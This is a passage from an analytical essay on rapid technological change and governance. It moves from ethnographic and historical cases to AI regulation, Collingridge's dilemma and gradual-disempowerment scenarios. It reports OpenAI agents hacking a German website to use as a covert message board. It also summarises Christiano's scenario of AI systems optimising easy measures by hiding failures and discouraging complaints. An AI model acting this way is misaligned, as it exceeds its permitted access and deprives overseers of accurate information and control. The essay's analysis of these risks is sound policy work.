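Finally, the axe had a place in the Yir Yoront's account of the universe. They belonged to about two dozen clans, each with its own totems, which were animals, objects and activities linked to the clan's mythical ancestors. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. People believed that the ancestors' actions had given each thing its place and that the world had not changed since.

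Steel axes began to arrive in the late nineteenth century, and many more came after Anglican missionaries opened a station nearby in 1915. The missionaries gave them to women and boys as well as men, at Christmas parties or in return for work. Older men tended to distrust the mission and stay away. The new axe was easy to use and did much the same jobs as the old one. Sharp saw no improvement in living standards, but some older men now had to borrow axes from their wives and sons. Trading partners mattered less, and the gatherings became duller.

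The Yir Yoront couldn't decide which clan the steel axe belonged to, because no myth settled the question. As an axe, it should have gone to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, but it came from white people, whom the Yir Yoront associated with ghosts, and ghosts belonged to the Corpse clan. Sharp thought people were starting to suspect that the myths were wrong.

The Yir Yoront had a good practical understanding of the steel axe, but in Sharp's view they were losing their orientation. He wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected this to get much worse, with the Yir Yoront losing faith in their ancestors' world and becoming anxious, aggressive or apathetic, as he believed people further south already had.

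Sharp warned that the axe was one of many changes and that nobody could separate its effects from those of the others, which included violence by cattlemen. In 1864 a party of cattlemen shot about thirty people in the area, probably including ancestors of the people Sharp knew. From about 1900, other cattlemen came to abduct people for work, and on at least one trip they killed a number of men and women. The despairing people to the south, whom Sharp took as a preview of the Yir Yoront's future, had lost control of their land as well as their stone axes, and lived on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns.

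### What John Taylor found

Sharp's account excited an Australian student, John Taylor, who decided to find out what had happened next. In 1968 he began fieldwork at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that had started as an Anglican mission thirty years earlier. Only some of the residents were Yir Yoront, and most came from neighbouring groups. But Sharp had studied several of these groups and thought others besides the Yir Yoront were close to collapse, so the settlement was a reasonable test of his prediction.

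*Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) compared events at Edward River with Sharp's forecast and with the Queensland government's expectation that, given modern houses, paid jobs and a court, it would become an ordinary country town. Both forecasts were wrong. The residents still relied on outside managers, but their beliefs had not collapsed. In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor reports that adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and that he could link their sacred sites to maps Sharp had made in the 1930s. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

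People had explained the newcomers by adding to their myths. In one old story, two brothers set fire to a huge hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people, and those who were burnt became the ancestors of other races. In another myth, God gave the old people guns, books and pencils, but they found the letters too hard and went home with spears instead.

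They also invented rituals. By custom, people abandoned a place where someone had died, but this became impractical once the government had built permanent houses. So they developed a "house opening" ceremony, with some dances in the style of the Torres Strait Islands and others taken from the old initiations. After the ceremony, a new family could move in.

The residents also didn't think they had to explain everything. They assumed that Europeans had their own "stories" to account for European things. When alcohol caused trouble, people would say, "We don't have the story for that thing", and add that they didn't yet know how to use it. They relied on knowledge they believed others had, much as someone in a lift relies on engineers.

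This kept the world intelligible but didn't make people's beliefs about it accurate. In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and wondered whether the tall buildings came from "story". Taylor assured him that people had built them. When they drove over an enormous steel bridge, the friend asked its name, and Taylor told him it was the Story Bridge, which is named after a prominent Queenslander, J. D. Story. The friend concluded that it must have grown up like a mangrove, and looked at the rest of the city without puzzlement. His explanation satisfied him but was wrong, so the survival of a belief system doesn't show that people understand their new circumstances.

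The settlement held its last initiation in 1946, and people stopped performing rites to increase their food supply once they could buy most of their food at the store. By 1988 alcohol abuse was widespread, and fights fairly often ended in killings. A defender of Sharp could call this a delayed form of the collapse he predicted. Taylor doesn't try to explain how these problems began. Macdonald argues in *Colonizing Processes, the Reach of the State and Ontological Violence* that Aboriginal Australians had rebuilt their social life around kin and place, and that government "self-management" programmes later undermined it. If this applies to Edward River, policy may have done more harm there than unfamiliar objects did.

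Taylor thinks Sharp misunderstood what totems were for. Sharp had recorded more than 220 of them for one clan of about 40 people. If all 26 clans he studied had as many, there would be about 5,000, enough for a nearly complete catalogue of the world with no room for anything new. Taylor couldn't find lists nearly as long. He argues that totems mark events in the myths that give each clan its right to land, and a system with that purpose doesn't need an entry for every imported tool. But he never collected a list from the clan Sharp had recorded, so he can't rule out that people had forgotten some of their totems. If he is right, Sharp overestimated how much of their world people need to explain to feel at home in it.

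The Siane, in the highlands of New Guinea, are a better test of what new tools do on their own. *Economic change among the Siane tribes of New Guinea* (Salisbury-Rowswell) reports that they used only stone tools in 1933 and had switched entirely to steel within twenty years. For the first twelve of those years, Europeans had no direct effect on their lives. The anthropologist, who later published as Richard Salisbury, estimated in *From Stone to Steel* (1962) that subsistence work fell from about 80 per cent of Siane men's working time to about 50 per cent. The men put the time they saved into ceremonies, exchange and fighting. Steel came to the Siane faster than to the Yir Yoront, and they used it to do more of what they already valued. But learning to use one better tool is much easier than adjusting to a new kind of economy.

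### Cargo

*It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) argues that the popular story of the "cargo cults" of Melanesia, the islands north-east of Australia, is largely fictional and leaves out decades of colonial oppression. In that story, islanders saw military aircraft bring in supplies during the Second World War, then built imitation runways to make the planes come back. People often use it as an example of complete failure to understand modern technology.

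The real movements varied widely, and some were older than the war. Lindstrom (2018), in *Cargo cults*, traces the name to a 1945 letter to a magazine in which a colonial resident complained about unrest. But in the early 1920s, people around Vailala in Papua already expected their ancestors to return on ghostly steamships full of goods. On the island of Tanna, followers of a mysterious figure called John Frum expected help from America, and American troops did land in the islands in 1942.

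Some followers believed that their ancestors were sending them goods and that Europeans were stealing the shipments. They were wrong about where the goods came from, but their sense of injustice was reasonable, since Europeans had far more goods and shared few of them. Lindstrom describes one theory that such movements arose mainly at a middle distance from colonial centres. People in remote places had little reason to resent the government, and people close to it could get both goods and some knowledge of how their rulers lived. People in between put up with colonial interference but got neither. On this theory, the movements were caused more by exclusion than by the speed of change.

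Most anthropologists have now dropped the label "cargo cult". McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, argues that cargo cults don't exist as a distinct phenomenon. In Bun, a village in Papua New Guinea, people expected all important change to be sudden and total, whether it came through a ritual, a new crop or a youth club. McDowell also describes two groups among the Kaliai people of New Britain, one that waited for the millennium and another that grew cash crops and set up companies. Both expected a new order to arrive all at once, though an official would probably have called the first group a cult and the second progressive.

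As Papua New Guinea's independence approached in 1975, people in Bun didn't know whether to expect earthquakes, heaven on earth or an Indonesian invasion. They hurried to arrange their children's marriages and settle their debts, preparations that would be useful in almost any case.

### Too many books

These societies faced change from outside, but sixteenth-century Europeans were overwhelmed by books they were producing themselves. The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009) that western European printers produced about 12.6 million copies of books before 1501 and about 79 million in the next fifty years. The scholar Erasmus asked, "Is there anywhere on earth exempt from these swarms of new books?"

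In *Too Much to Know* (2010), the historian Ann Blair describes how scholars responded to having more books than they could read. The Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books", and in 1545 he published a bibliography of some 10,000 works. He also explained how to make an index by writing the entries on one side of a sheet of paper, cutting them apart and sorting the slips. Other scholars compiled huge collections of extracts so that readers could find a useful passage without reading the original. From 1665, subscribers could use learned journals to find out which new books were worth reading.

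These aids could be overwhelming too. One of the most ambitious collections, Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum vitae humanae*, more than tripled in length between 1565 and 1586. In 1685 the French critic Adrien Baillet still feared that the growing mass of books would return Europe to barbarism. He was wrong, partly because scholars had learned to skim, look things up and ignore most new books.

Scholars could also build on methods that predated printing. Blair shows that they had complained of too many books long before then, and that by the thirteenth century they already had alphabetical indexes and large compilations. They had a lot of time to adapt, too, because after the initial surge, book production took about 250 years to grow another eightfold, or less than 1 per cent a year.

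An index helps readers find a passage but can't make them agree on what it means. The economist Jared Rubin found in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a printing press by 1500 were 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600 than similar cities without one. Western Christians had shared a Church, and within a few generations many of them were fighting over what to believe. Printing was only one cause, since princes also wanted Church land and independence from Rome. Scholars were coping fairly well with the number of books even as their societies were losing much of their shared understanding of the world. Most Europeans couldn't read and left few records of what they thought of these changes.

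### American nervousness

Railways and the telegraph changed daily life faster than printing had. A journey from New York to Chicago took about three weeks in 1830 and about two days by 1857. Messages had taken more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship, but after 1866 they could cross by cable in minutes.

In 1869 the New York doctor George Beard popularised the name "neurasthenia" for a condition of exhausted nerves, whose symptoms included tiredness, headaches, poor sleep and anxiety. In *American Nervousness* (1881) he blamed it on modern civilisation, above all on steam power, newspapers and magazines, the telegraph, the sciences and the mental activity of women. He argued that merchants, who had once waited weeks for news of foreign prices, now had to worry about them every day. He compared the nervous system to one of Edison's electric circuits, which had a limited supply of force,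 so if modern life kept adding lamps, they would all grow dim or some would go out.

This is close to the theory Toffler proposed ninety years later, and it has similar weaknesses. Beard relied mainly on his own patients and his impressions of American life, and he counted bad teeth and early baldness among the signs of nervousness. He also thought the illness mostly affected refined people who did mental work, so the diagnosis was rather flattering to those who received it.

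Neurasthenia became a rarer diagnosis in the twentieth century, although life didn't slow down. Doctors found no damage in the nerves and began to divide the broad condition into narrower ones. In 1895 Sigmund Freud argued that anxiety neurosis should be a separate illness. Ruth Taylor's *Death of neurasthenia and its psychological reincarnation* (2001) used the records of a London neurological hospital and found that neurasthenia had affected men and women of all classes. She concluded that the illness hadn't disappeared and that doctors had given the same complaints psychological names.

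Doctors in China kept diagnosing neurasthenia for longer. In 1982 the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman reported that 87 of 100 patients diagnosed with it in Hunan met the American criteria for major depression. So the patients' suffering was real, but the history of the diagnosis can't show that trains or telegrams caused it, because changes in how often doctors used the word mostly reflect changes in medicine.

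In the 1880s, American railway companies removed some of the confusion the railways had brought by simplifying timekeeping, without anyone having to learn faster. Towns set their clocks by the sun, and the railways ran on about fifty different times. On 18 November 1883 the companies replaced these with a few standard zones. Some towns objected, but travellers had fewer times to keep track of.

### Two lives in one body

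The closest precedents for a century of change in a decade come from East Asia, where several countries industrialised much faster than Europe or the United States had.

Within a few years of 1868, Japan's new rulers abolished the feudal domains, introduced compulsory schooling and conscription, and built railways and a telegraph network. In December 1872 they announced that the country would switch to the Western calendar on 1 January, giving people about three weeks' notice. The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi said that his generation seemed to have lived two lives in one body. As a young man he had spent years learning Dutch, then visited the new port of Yokohama in 1859 and found that he couldn't read the shop signs, because the foreigners there mostly used English. He started again with English and later became famous for explaining the West to Japanese readers.

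Others understood less of what was happening. An official notice about conscription used the phrase "blood tax", and rumours spread that the government would literally take people's blood. Riots followed in 1873. The rioters had other grievances, including the loss of their sons' labour, so the misunderstanding probably wasn't the only cause.

But Japan could learn from people who already understood the new technologies. The government sent officials and students abroad and hired foreign experts at high salaries. British engineers directed the building of the first railway, which opened in 1872. By 1880, Japanese engineers had built a line between Kyoto and Ōtsu, including a mountain tunnel, without foreigners in charge.

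Economic growth is a poor measure of how disorienting this period was in Japan, because most of the upheaval was in institutions and ways of life. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per head grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913, slightly slower than in the United States.

On Maddison's figures, South Korea's income per head rose about sevenfold between 1960 and 1990, or nearly 7 per cent a year. The same rise had taken the United States about 120 years and Britain about 260. Over the same three decades, the share of South Koreans living in towns and cities rose from just over a quarter to nearly three quarters.

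The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup uses the term "compressed modernity" for what happens when a country goes through changes in a few decades that took other countries centuries, so that very different ways of life exist side by side. Grandparents, parents and children in one family can hold ideas about marriage and duty from different eras. They might therefore have much less of a shared reality than their ancestors did.

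In *Compressed Modernity and Its Discontents* (1999), Chang also links disasters to the rush. A bridge in Seoul collapsed in 1994, killing 32 people, and a department store collapsed the next year, killing 502. But greed and poor supervision caused the store's collapse more than a lack of knowledge did. Engineers knew how to build a safe store, but the owners had added a floor to an already weak structure, and managers kept it open on the day it fell despite serious cracks.

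There is also good evidence that South Koreans still understood their society. In June 1987, after almost three decades of rapid growth, huge crowds protested against the military government and won direct presidential elections. They knew who held power and what they wanted to change, and they acted together.

Like Japan, South Korea could copy countries that had industrialized earlier. When the carmaker Hyundai wanted to produce its own model in the 1970s, it hired a former British Leyland executive, commissioned an Italian designer and used Japanese engines. Ordinary Koreans could look at Tokyo or Los Angeles and see roughly what their own lives might soon be like. Because the countries they copied were further ahead, what they learned was less likely to be out of date. They could also skip inventions that had failed elsewhere, which left them less to learn.

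### Richer and less satisfied

China's economy grew even faster, by about 9 per cent a year per person between 1990 and 2010. The economist Richard Easterlin is known for arguing that economic growth doesn't make countries happier in the long run. In *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), he and his colleagues compared several surveys. Average consumption rose about fourfold, but life satisfaction fell until some time between 2000 and 2005, then partly recovered. In one survey, the average on a ten-point scale fell from 7.29 in 1990 to 6.53 in 2001, then rose to 6.76 in 2007.

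Satisfaction fell among the poorest third of people and rose among the richest third, who probably saw at least as much change in how they lived, so future shock doesn't seem to explain the national decline well. Easterlin and his colleagues mainly blame unemployment and the loss of welfare provided by state employers. State firms laid off tens of millions of workers in those years. The 1990 survey also included too many city dwellers, who had the most secure jobs at the time, so it may exaggerate how satisfied the whole country was.

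Suicide rates don't show a consistent effect of rapid change either. In China the rate fell by more than half between the late 1990s and about 2010, perhaps partly because many people left villages where pesticides were at hand. In South Korea the rate roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. Much of that increase came after the 1997 financial crisis, when growth was already slowing, and the rate was especially high among old people, nearly half of whom were poor by Korean standards.

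None of this measures understanding. A contented investor could be badly mistaken about the economy, and nobody seems to have tested people in these countries every few years to see how accurately they could describe their own society.

### How far the cases carry over

| Case | Speed of change | Who understood it | People's picture of the world | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yir Yoront and their neighbours | Steel largely replaced stone over about 40 years | Europeans | Beliefs survived with new myths, but initiations ended | Killings, abductions, mission and state control |
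| Siane | Steel replaced stone within 20 years | Europeans, at a distance | Exchange and ceremonies continued | No direct European influence for the first 12 years |
| Melanesian movements | A few decades | Europeans, who shared little of what they knew | New prophecies, and later some lasting churches and parties | Colonial rule and a world war |
| Europe after printing | Sixfold rise in books in 50 years, then much slower growth | Scholars, each in part | Scholars coped, but Christians divided | Political and religious conflict |
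| Railways and telegraph in the US | Travel times cut from weeks to days within 30 years | Engineers and companies | People adapted, though many reported nervous illness | Crowded cities and financial crises |
| Meiji Japan | New institutions within a few years, income up 1.5% a year | Foreign experts, then Japanese ones | Rumours and riots, then mass schooling | Civil war and pressure from foreign powers |
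| South Korea, 1960–1990 | Income up nearly 7% a year | Foreign firms, then Korean ones | Generations grew apart, but citizens could still organise | Military rule and poverty |
| China, 1990–2010 | Income up about 9% a year | Foreign and Chinese firms | Satisfaction fell and partly recovered; no measure of understanding | Mass layoffs, lost welfare and censorship |

None of these cases provides good evidence that speed alone left people unable to understand their society. The people who suffered most had usually also lost land, work or relatives. This seriously weakens the view that human minds break down once change passes a certain rate. It is also a reason for caution about predicting collapse from a list of new inventions, as Sharp did from a list of totems.

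A technology explosion would differ from all of these cases, in which either somebody had already lived with the new technology or the change was slow enough for people to develop their own ways of coping. If AI kept inventing things new to everyone, no country would be further ahead for others to copy. AI systems might take the place of the foreign engineers in Meiji Japan. But the Japanese learned enough from those engineers to build their own tunnel eight years after the first railway opened, and people might not learn as much from AI if it kept moving on to something else.

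Change driven by AI could also be faster than anything in the table. Even China's growth fell short of the 12.5 per cent a year needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, and it came largely from building more factories and adopting existing methods. These cases are therefore a better guide to a future in which AI helps known technologies spread quickly than to one in which it keeps producing unfamiliar ones.

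The evidence also comes mostly from people who did well enough to leave a record. Fukuzawa wrote an autobiography, but few of the farmers who rioted in 1873 did. Sharp spent almost three years among the Yir Yoront, and in hundreds of interviews nobody mentioned the shootings of 1864. He knew about them from a diary the cattlemen had kept.

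## What happens to public decisions when few understand the situation

Unlike the Yir Yoront, who had no say in how missionaries handed out steel axes, citizens of a democracy have some say over new technology. They don't have to get a decision right the first time if they can correct it later. Correcting a mistake takes five steps: the technology does harm, someone notices, someone works out the cause, people agree on a remedy, and the remedy takes effect.

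These steps took most of a century for leaded petrol. American filling stations began to sell it in 1923, because lead stopped engines from knocking. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* cites it as an example of a technology whose harm people recognised only later. A few doctors objected within two years, but researchers took decades to show how much lead ordinary people were absorbing. The US government began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Drivers were still using much the same fuel by then, so the remedy still fitted the problem.

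### A five-year remedy for a two-year product

Suppose a company sells banks an AI system for judging loan applications, and the system wrongly rejects people who have recently moved house. It takes six months for anyone to notice, a year to find the cause, two and a half years to agree on a rule and another year for the banks to comply, or five years in all. If banks keep the system for twenty years, the rule protects applicants for fifteen of them. If the company replaces the system every two years, banks are using the third version by the time the rule takes effect.

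If a remedy takes T years and a product lasts R years, the remedy protects people for this share of the product's life:

1 − T/R, or zero if T is larger than R

Cutting the sequence from five years to two and a half would still protect nobody from a product that lasts only two years. The sequence would have to take one year to protect people for even half of the product's life.

The rule is still useful if the third version has the same fault as the first. If a fault has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each replacement, it has a 64 per cent chance of being in the third version (0.8 × 0.8). If new versions work so differently that a fault has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving each replacement, that figure falls to 9 per cent. Fast replacement has the advantage that a fault that doesn't survive does harm for two years instead of five, but the next version may have a new fault that nobody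 has found yet.

Some of the steps may also take longer when technology changes quickly. People may not notice a new kind of harm, and *Digital whiplash* argues that digital surveillance gives few perceptible signs. Sometimes the people who know about a harm keep quiet. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of it on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) points out that the Senate was still on its summer break.

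Rapid change also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. Researchers often compare places that adopted a technology early with places that adopted it late, but they can't do this if everyone gets it on the same day. And if phones, schools and employers all change in the same year, it is hard to tell which of them is making teenagers sleep badly.

### Cultural lag and Collingridge's dilemma

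In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a new technology and the laws and customs that suit it. His main example was industrial accidents. By about 1870 machines were injuring large numbers of American workers, but under the law, an injured worker still had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. States began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910.

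Ogburn assumed that technology changes first and society follows. *How Social Engineering Drives Technology* (Burja, 2020) argues that societies adopt technology by deliberately redesigning themselves, which requires working institutions. If so, weak institutions would delay the technology as well as the remedies for its problems, and the lag between the two might not grow. This argument fits electric factories better than it fits Muse, since millions of people set up Muse accounts within weeks without waiting for any institution to change.

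The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change course while a technology is new, but it doesn't yet know what the effects will be. By the time it knows, people depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* describes how the car determined the layout of cities and changed how people got food, found work and met one another. A city could have kept cars out cheaply in 1910, when few people could have foreseen the smog. By 1960 it could measure the smog, but many residents had no other way to get to work.

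Faster adoption would leave less time between the first evidence that a technology is harmful and when people depend on it. Replacing products faster might help, since people are unlikely to get very attached to a product that lasts two years. But people could easily switch from one AI agent to another and still find it very hard to manage without any.

Because the effects of a technology are hard to foresee, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies that they could later give up or change. A tax office that tried out AI agents, for example, could keep its paper forms and enough staff to process them. The office would need this backup if the agents failed, but until then the yearly expense would look like a waste of money.

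### When all the figures look good

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a society in which people stop noticing harm because the things they measure keep improving. He notes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test a thousand messages to see which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano thinks AI will make people much better at achieving goals they can measure quickly than goals they can't.

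Christiano applies this to companies, investors, lawmakers and the police. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first the easiest way may be to prevent crime, but later it may be easier to hide police failures and discourage complaints. Officials can choose better measures, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to correct, so they give the job of correcting it to AI as well, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure.

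Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would have a vague sense of it and demand reform without knowing what to reform. Experts would honestly disagree, partly because people really would be getting richer. Any country that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily.

Some of this could happen even if people understood it perfectly. A police chief whose budget depends on complaint figures has a reason to manipulate them even if everyone knows they are misleading. A country may keep racing because its rivals are, however well its leaders understand the danger. But the step in the scenario where people can no longer fix their measures does require a loss of understanding.

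The crime figures for England and Wales show that people can catch this kind of failure, but may do so slowly. In 2014 inspectors found that the police were failing to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them. Statisticians already had grounds for suspicion, because police figures had been falling faster than those from a household survey that had measured people's experience of crime since the early 1980s. But the survey had missed much of the move to online crime. It included questions about fraud and computer misuse only from October 2015, and the first full estimates of these crimes nearly doubled the survey's total.

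### Influence without understanding, and understanding without influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system planning it. In their view, governments serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, much as some oil states fund themselves from oil and largely ignore their people. Automated police and soldiers couldn't refuse an order to put down a protest.

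Both of these steps can happen even if people understand their situation. The South Koreans who won direct elections in 1987 knew who held power, but the government also needed them as factory workers and soldiers. People who understood their situation just as well would have less influence over a government that could manage without them. Understanding would help most at the start, while voters could still stop the government from automating its army.

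In their account of law, politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means, until citizens couldn't understand the rules without AI help. Most people already need a lawyer for anything complicated, but a human lawyer understands the rules and can explain them to a journalist or a judge.

Part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture depends on speed. People slowly develop what they call cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of distrusting spam email, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Another part of the argument, which would hold at any speed, is that AI systems could keep spreading an idea however many people it ruined. Until now, very harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities that held them.

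Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how long this would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If people noticed halfway and could still agree on a remedy, the process might stop there.

### Has society lost its ability to absorb shocks?

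The bloggers Gabe and Shimi think societies used to be better at correcting such mistakes (*The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, 2026). They argue that every new technology causes a shock at first, because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones, and that laws, customs and treaties then absorb the shock. In recent decades, they say, technology has sped up while these institutions have grown weaker and more rigid, so society no longer recovers from one shock before the next arrives.

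Nuclear technology has been cited as an example of a shock that society absorbed. The bomb preceded civilian nuclear electricity by about a decade, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. However, the bomb came first largely because governments were paying for weapons during a war. With X-rays, the beneficial use came first, and doctors were using them to find broken bones within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement. Institutions were also slow to adapt to nuclear technology. Countries didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, six years after the Cuban missile crisis came close to ending in nuclear war.

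Junk food and social media have been cited as recent shocks that society has failed to absorb. Neither fits the idea that destruction is easier than construction, since companies sell both by giving people something they enjoy. Junk food is also a poor example of change that came too fast, because governments have had decades to respond to rising obesity and have mostly disagreed about what to do or been unwilling to do it.

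Institutions weren't obviously better at adapting to change in the past. Hudson Institute's *The Big Shift* says American government at every level failed to handle the rapid growth of cities after the Civil War, leaving people with bad housing, dangerous food and heavy pollution. Injured workers waited about forty years for compensation laws. More recently, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two years after British scientists reported a hole in it. *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change* argues that societies have become better at adapting over the long run, even relative to the pace of change.

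The evidence fits a weaker claim than Gabe and Shimi's, which is that societies have often taken decades to deal with a harmful technology and often still do. Shocks could then pile up just because they come faster, even if institutions are as good as ever. Gabe and Shimi also believe that AI will by default lead to human extinction, but they leave that argument for a later article.

### Lawmaking in 2026

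American attempts to regulate AI give some idea of how long it takes to agree on a remedy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had drafted a bill. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor.

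Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that there were three serious bills by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim et al. consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

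If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in mid-2028. If AI models' efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, they would be 64 times as efficient by then. That trend is only a year old and may not last, but a regulator could easily spend the 18 months preparing to test models that companies had already replaced.

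The delay serves a purpose, since a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a similar proposal would have real force only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

The European Union has already faced a situation like the worked example. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out nineteen months later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to change the Act to cover models of that kind. It could do so because it was still negotiating the Act, which became law in 2024. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the EU would have had a new law that didn't properly cover it.

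### Rules that don't depend on the details

Legislators don't always need to understand a technology to regulate it. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that May Donoghue, who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer, could sue the manufacturer. The decision rested on a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts have since applied it to products the judges could not have imagined. In the loan example, a rule that made the supplier pay for wrongful rejections would work as well for the third version as for the first. It would also give the supplier, which knows the system best, a reason to look for faults.

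American lawmakers are considering the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care.

But liability still requires someone to notice the harm and find its cause. It works well when one person finds a snail in a bottle, but badly when a system makes loans slightly worse for millions of people who can't tell that this has happened. Compensation also can't undo a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability is the hardest part to pin down in the proposal it reviewed, because the proposal states a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

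Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, also thinks AI moves too fast for detailed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues for competing independent verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Legislators would then need to understand less, but the verifiers would have to get access to each new model and understand it. They might still not be able to tell the public much, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

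### What emergencies can and can't do

*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) warns of a vicious circle in which overloaded institutions govern AI badly, which lets AI overload them further. In an emergency, however, institutions can drop almost everything else. During the American banking crisis of 1933, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day, though most members of the House hadn't seen a printed copy. Three days later, President Franklin Roosevelt explained on the radio which banks would reopen and why it was safe to use them. Within two weeks, according to the economist William Silber, people had put more than half of their hoarded cash back in the banks.

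Congress acted quickly because lawmakers went ahead without much of the understanding they normally want. The broadcast worked like the village loudspeaker in Mexico, since each listener could expect others to leave their money in the bank.

Alarm has sped up politics in 2026 too. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April.

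But a bank run is obvious to everyone, and the slow changes Christiano describes might never cause an emergency. He also points out that if people handle small failures well, they may get no medium-sized ones to warn them before a disaster.

### Choosing the pace

A society could also decide how fast technology may change. In the loan example, people would get the same protection if the remedy took one year instead of five or if each version lasted ten years instead of two. Limiting the pace partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can do it without knowing what anyone will invent.

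The SAFE AI Act would let a government body limit how fast the capabilities of AI companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the body ban fully automated AI research. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), they report that California may act sooner. A report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that the state be able to cap AI's ability to improve itself, and the governor-elect has promised to work on the report's recommendations from January. The article also quotes Christiano, who now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and thinks people will probably have to slow the process down.

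To limit the pace of AI progress, regulators would first need a way to measure it. If they allowed capabilities to double no more than once a year, the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests would easily break the limit when judged by efficiency, but would meet it when judged by the quality of their best results, which takes over a year to double. A limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research would be easier to check, but companies could still find ways to get more out of each chip. Even if models stopped improving, society would keep changing for years as people put the existing ones to use.

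Slowing AI development could lead to many preventable deaths. Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023, so if better AI would lead to a way of ending it, each year of delay would mean roughly that many more deaths. A country that slowed down alone might also fall behind its rivals. Officials with the power to halt a model could use that power against companies they disliked. And if every company had to improve at the same rate, the leading one would stay ahead.

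The harm from going too slowly can be even harder to notice than the harm from going too fast. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed many of its nuclear power stations early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants produced more of the electricity and polluted the air. These deaths were harder to notice than the accident, which people all over the world had watched on television, because nobody could identify which Germans had died from the extra pollution. A government that slowed AI would face the same difficulty, and its best evidence of what its citizens were missing might come from countries that hadn't slowed down.

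## Whether AI can keep people informed

A society could try to help people understand change sooner instead of slowing it down. The AI that speeds up invention can also explain what it has invented, whenever and as often as people ask.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, despite very persuasive propaganda. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they propose three kinds of tool. An AI fact-checker would spot misleading claims as they spread and add the missing context. An AI forecaster would build a track record by making predictions that people could later score. An AI adviser would help people think through hard decisions, such as which policy to support.

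A fact-checker could improve practical understanding, for example by telling a shopper that a new battery doesn't last as long as the advert says. A forecaster would mostly help with orientation. Someone choosing a career can use a good forecast of which jobs will exist in ten years without knowing the reasons for it. An adviser could also give people causal understanding, but only if they follow its reasoning. Someone who takes the advice without doing so is relying on an expert, as lift passengers rely on engineers.

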